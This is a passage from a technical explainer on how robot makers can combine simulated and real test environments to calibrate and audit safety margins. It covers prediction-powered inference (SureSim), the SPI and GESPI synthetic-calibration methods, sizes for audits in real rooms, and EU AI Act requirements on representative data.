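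The method for grouped data described earlier sets a higher threshold when the scenes are variants of a few homes. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score with 1,000 independent homes, but the 990th smallest with ten homes and 100 variants of each. Generating 1,000 variants per home does not help, because the threshold is then the 9,900th smallest of 10,000 scores, which is the same proportion.

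This calculation also assumes that the simulated arrangements in each home are exchangeable with the ones the robot would encounter there. A program that scatters chairs at random violates this assumption. Scanning the same home on several days would show how its occupants move things, and each scan would provide a real arrangement.

The published studies cover few places. Jain and colleagues built 21 scenes, including 15 for training. *GASE* has nine, Nishizawa and colleagues have three, and Liu and colleagues have one. Larger collections of scanned rooms exist, such as the Habitat-Matterport dataset with 1,000 buildings, but they are not random samples of any robot maker's customers' buildings.

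Fast capture is therefore more useful for adding homes than for adding variants. At 20 minutes of work per scene, 29 homes would take about ten hours plus travel, while measuring 29 real rooms at all 2,000 positions would take about 165 hours. Whole homes would take longer than Jain and colleagues' tabletop scenes, and Liu and colleagues describe processing large spaces as slow, but most of the processing is computer time. If the engineers choose the homes at random from the deployment population, 29 are enough for 85% coverage with 99% confidence in simulated copies of such homes. Whether the margin also holds in the real homes depends on the errors the reconstruction adds or leaves out.

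## Using a few real scenes with many simulated ones

Engineers who have scanned many homes can also test the robot in a few of the real ones and compare each result with the result in the simulated copy. The average difference shows how far off the simulation tends to be, and the engineers can use it to correct the results from all the copies.

### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a company scans the homes of 220 randomly chosen customers and runs the robot once in a simulated copy of each. The company then picks 20 of these homes at random for real trials. The robot crosses the living room safely in 14 of the 20 real homes (70%) and in 16 of their copies (80%), so the simulation overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the other 200 copies, the robot succeeds 150 times (75%). Subtracting 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 65% for its real success rate.

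This estimate is lower than the 70% measured in the 20 real homes because it allows for those homes probably being easier than most. The robot did better in their simulated copies than in the simulated copies of other homes.

In general, let $Y_i$ be the real result in home $i$ and $F_i$ the simulated one. With $n$ pairs and $N$ homes tested only in simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}F_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

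Angelopoulos and co-workers introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Astronomers can use it when people have classified a few galaxy images and a neural network has classified the rest. The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, because the simulator's average is added once and subtracted once.

A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. With many simulated homes, the variance of the estimate is close to $\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)/n$, while $n$ real trials alone give $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences $Y-F$ vary less than the real results $Y$. If $Y$ and $F$ have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

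### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied this estimator to robots and called the method SureSim. Its main version differs slightly from the formula above because it averages the simulated results over all $n+N$ environments. Its confidence interval is valid for small samples, assuming only that results lie between 0 and 1.

They tested two control programs on a robot arm. The first, a diffusion policy, had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on putting other objects there. The second, π0, is a general-purpose program that follows written instructions. They had trained it further to put seven objects into a box, using 40 demonstrations per object.

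The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The team made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and copied the table, cameras and background into a simulator. For the additional simulated trials, they took up to 2,100 other objects from an existing library.

Real and simulated runs are hard to pair because the same program can, by chance, succeed on one attempt and drop the object on the next. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in both settings and compared the result from each real starting position with the average of 20 simulated runs, which began at slightly different points within a 2 by 2 cm square. They also gave partial credit, such as half a point for a grasp without a correct placement.

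To measure the saving, they calculated how many hardware trials a conventional confidence interval would need to be equally narrow. Each row of the table uses 60 pairs and a 90% confidence level.

| Program | Correlation in pairs | Variance of real results | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five starting positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
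| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, SureSim narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Without simulation, the same precision would take roughly 80 trials instead of 60.

In the last row, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. The robot, simulator and program were the same as in the row above, but the team left out the hardest starting position. The robot's average score then rose to 98%, and the few remaining failures in simulation did not match those in reality. A robot that is nearly ready for sale should also fail rarely, so simulation may not help there either.

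More simulated trials cannot make up for a weak correlation. In a check with π0 at four starting positions, the team reused library objects to reach 50,000 simulated trials. The interval had almost stopped narrowing by 5,000 trials, because its width then depended on the 60 pairs.

SureSim's guarantee also requires all $n+N$ environments to be independent draws from the deployment population, and the paired ones, those tested both in simulation and in reality, to be a random selection from them. The library objects only approximate such draws, even though the team removed those with no counterpart among the real objects. With four starting positions, π0 scored 82.0% on the simulated copies of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects, which suggests that the library objects were harder. The correction cannot remove this difference because it measures the simulator's error only on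 the paired objects.

SureSim bounds a program's average performance and does not provide a calibration threshold. It could still help engineers check a threshold they have already fixed. They would record a 1 for each room whose score is within the threshold and a 0 for every other room. SureSim would then bound the average of these values, which is the coverage.

Even a good simulator may only modestly reduce the number of real rooms needed. In the earlier example, the scores are perfectly correlated because every real score is exactly 0.10 m above its simulated counterpart. But in about 15% of rooms, a margin of 0.61 m is wide enough in simulation or in reality but not both. Thirty pairs are then as informative as about 50 real rooms.

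### The same estimator in a scanned scene

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the estimator with Gaussian splatting. They scanned a robot arm's workspace with a phone, removed irrelevant parts of the reconstruction and aligned the rest with the simulator's cameras and robot. The arm had to grasp an E-shaped block.

They tested π0 and its successor, π0.5, with 1,000 simulated trials each. They also collected three separate sets of 20 pairs for each program to see how much the estimates vary, and used another 300 real trials per program as the reference.

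| Program | Hardware-only estimates | Corrected estimates | Result of 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0. The largest error fell from 10 to 6 points for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 points for π0.

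These improvements may be largely luck. Xu and colleagues report that simulation and reality gave different outcomes in 19 of 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0, which correspond to correlations of about 0.32 and 0.48. If the estimates are based on these outcomes, the differences between simulated and real results vary more than the real results do, so simulation should not help. A corrected estimate for π0.5 from 20 pairs would have a standard error of about 12 points, compared with 10 for hardware alone. Three estimates as close together as the reported ones would then occur only about one time in twenty for each program.

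The experiment varied the position of one block in one workspace. It shows that laboratories need little equipment to apply the estimator to scanned scenes, but it provides no evidence about performance in other places.

### Simulated scores within real limits

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) presents SPI, a method that takes a threshold from a large synthetic calibration set and uses a small real set to limit how far that threshold can be wrong. The real and synthetic cases do not have to be paired.

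The paper describes the method as a mapping from real scores to synthetic ones, but the calculation reduces to a simple rule:

1. Compute the scores in the real rooms and in the simulated rooms, and sort each list.
2. Take the simulated threshold. For 90% coverage and 1,000 simulated rooms, this is the 902nd smallest score, one place higher than usual.
3. Choose a lower and an upper limit from the real scores. Their positions depend on the numbers of real and simulated rooms, the coverage target and a setting $\beta$, which was 0.4 in the tests. A smaller $\beta$ puts the limits further apart.
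4. Use the simulated threshold if it lies between the limits. Otherwise, use the limit it has crossed.

The 19 invented room scores from the beginning illustrate this. For 90% coverage, 1,000 simulated rooms and $\beta = 0.4$, the limits are the 17th and 19th smallest real scores, 35 and 80 cm. (Calibration on the real rooms alone would use the 18th, 47 cm.) A simulated threshold of 41 cm lies between the limits, so the margin is 41 cm. If the simulation is too easy and gives 25 cm, the margin is the lower limit, 35 cm, and if it gives 120 cm, the margin is the upper limit, 80 cm.

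The margin always lies between the 17th and 19th smallest real scores, so by the rank argument, coverage is at least 17/20 (85%) and at most 19/20 (95%). These limits hold however poorly the simulation matches reality, as long as the real rooms are exchangeable with the new one.

A good simulation makes the margin more stable. With 19 real rooms alone, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points around 90%. With many simulated scores that have the right distribution, the typical deviation under SPI is about 3 points. Matching this without simulation would take about 100 real rooms.

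Engineers may even use the same few real rooms to adjust the simulated scores to match the real ones. If the real scores are about 10 cm higher, engineers can estimate that shift and add it to every simulated score before computing the threshold. The worst-case limits still hold because they depend only on the positions of the real scores.

The generalisation, GESPI, works with other statistical methods besides conformal prediction. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, run the chosen method three times. For a safety margin, the runs produce these thresholds:

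- $T_{\text{real}}(\varepsilon)$, from the real rooms at the intended failure rate $\varepsilon$.
- $T_{\text{real}}(\varepsilon+\eta)$, from the real rooms at a slightly higher failure rate.
- $T_{\text{pool}}(\varepsilon)$, from the real and simulated rooms together at the intended rate.

The final threshold is

$$T=\min\big\{T_{\text{real}}(\varepsilon),\ \max\{T_{\text{pool}}(\varepsilon),\,T_{\text{real}}(\varepsilon+\eta)\}\big\}$$

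With the 19 rooms, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the pooled threshold can only set the margin between 35 and 47 cm. GESPI therefore never gives a wider margin than the real rooms alone. In return, the engineer accepts that coverage could be as low as 85% if the simulation is bad. The paper describes $\eta$ as the coverage an engineer must be willing to give up to use synthetic data.

Both methods are most useful when there are too few real cases for ordinary calibration to give a finite threshold. The first paper tested this on photographs from 30 ImageNet categories, with 15 real calibration images, 1,000 generated ones and a 95% coverage target. Ordinary calibration needs at least 19 real images for this target, so with 15 it had to include every category in its answer. SPI gave smaller sets of categories. With 15 real images, its threshold is the larger of the simulated threshold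 and the highest real score, so coverage cannot fall below 15/16, or 93.75%.

The GESPI tests also show that calibrating on realistic generated images can give poor coverage. The generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked good, but calibrating on generated images alone covered only about 60% of real husky photographs instead of the target 95%. With $\eta$ set to 2 percentage points, GESPI guarantees average coverage of at least 93% for each category.

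That guarantee, like SPI's, is an average over calibration sets. For magpies, a threshold set at the 93% level from the few real images sometimes had a true coverage as low as 60%, because the images drawn happened to be unusually easy. GESPI's coverage stayed close to 95% and varied much less, but only because the generated magpies were realistic enough. A manufacturer that wants 99% confidence in a particular threshold, regardless of the simulation's quality, still needs the larger number of real rooms calculated earlier.

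Neither paper tests a robot. Their other experiments include work on medical survey data, protein structures and outlier detection, and no robot application of either method appears to have been published. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) name robotics as a field where data are scarce and simulators as a possible source of more, but this is only a proposal. A team that already has simulated calibration scores could easily run a robot test, because it would need only 15 to 20 labelled real rooms for calibration and a separate set to check coverage.

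Engineers who want to avoid any loss of coverage can instead use simulation before calibration. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that synthetic data can help determine how a threshold varies from case to case without affecting average coverage, provided the final calibration data remain untouched. For example, engineers could use simulation to learn how much wider the margin should be in cluttered rooms, then scale all the margins by a factor computed only from real rooms. The usual coverage guarantee would still hold, and the simulation would affect only how well the margins fit each room.

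### Auditing a simulated threshold

If a company has already calibrated in simulation, it can test the threshold in real rooms. Suppose the threshold promises 90% coverage, and engineers measure the scores in 20 randomly chosen deployment rooms. They reject the threshold if five or more scores exceed it. If the true coverage is 90%, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with a mean of two, and the chance of a false alarm is

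$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{20}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,20-j}\approx 4\%$$

Chenni and colleagues measured coverage of 66% on spacecraft photographs under a direct lamp and 80.4% under diffuse light. Both are realistic cases for an audit to detect, and the table shows how often audits of different sizes would detect losses that large.

| Real rooms | Reject at | False alarm | Detects 66% coverage | Detects 80.4% coverage |
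|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 failures | 4% | 86% | 35% |
| 40 | 8 failures | 4% | 98% | 54% |
| 60 | 11 failures | 3% | over 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 16 failures | 4% | over 99% | 85% |

Auditing twenty rooms usually reveals a severe mismatch, but it misses a doubling of the failure rate about two-thirds of the time. An audit of practical size therefore protects mainly against gross errors in the simulation.

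Passing the audit does not show that coverage is 90%. A threshold can fail in four of the 20 rooms and still pass, and a threshold with a true coverage of 60% would have four or fewer failures 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, the engineers would need to test 29 rooms with no failures.

The audit can detect some mismatches more reliably if engineers record the scores and not just the number of failures. In the example where real scores are 10 cm higher than simulated ones, comparing average scores in 20 rooms detects the shift about 70% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Counting failures against the 85% threshold, and rejecting at six or more, detects it 57% of the time, with a 7% false alarm rate. But the average can miss a few very large errors, so engineers should look at both.

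If the threshold fails, the engineers can add a robust margin or recalibrate with the real scores. The GESPI paper suggests a similar comparison of real and synthetic errors to decide whether to use the synthetic data. This comparison can be part of the method, which then uses only the real data if the real and synthetic errors differ too much. The engineers do not have to set aside separate rooms for the comparison, because the final margin stays between the same two real thresholds whatever the outcome.

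### Requirements in EU law

EU law requires representative data and credible simulations but does not mention exchangeability or conformal prediction. Article 10 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work. The Act defines validation data to include data for tuning a trained system's non-learnable parameters, so the definition probably covers a calibration set. Automated vehicles have their own approval rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence but must show that their simulation tools are credible, including by comparing simulated results with physical tests.
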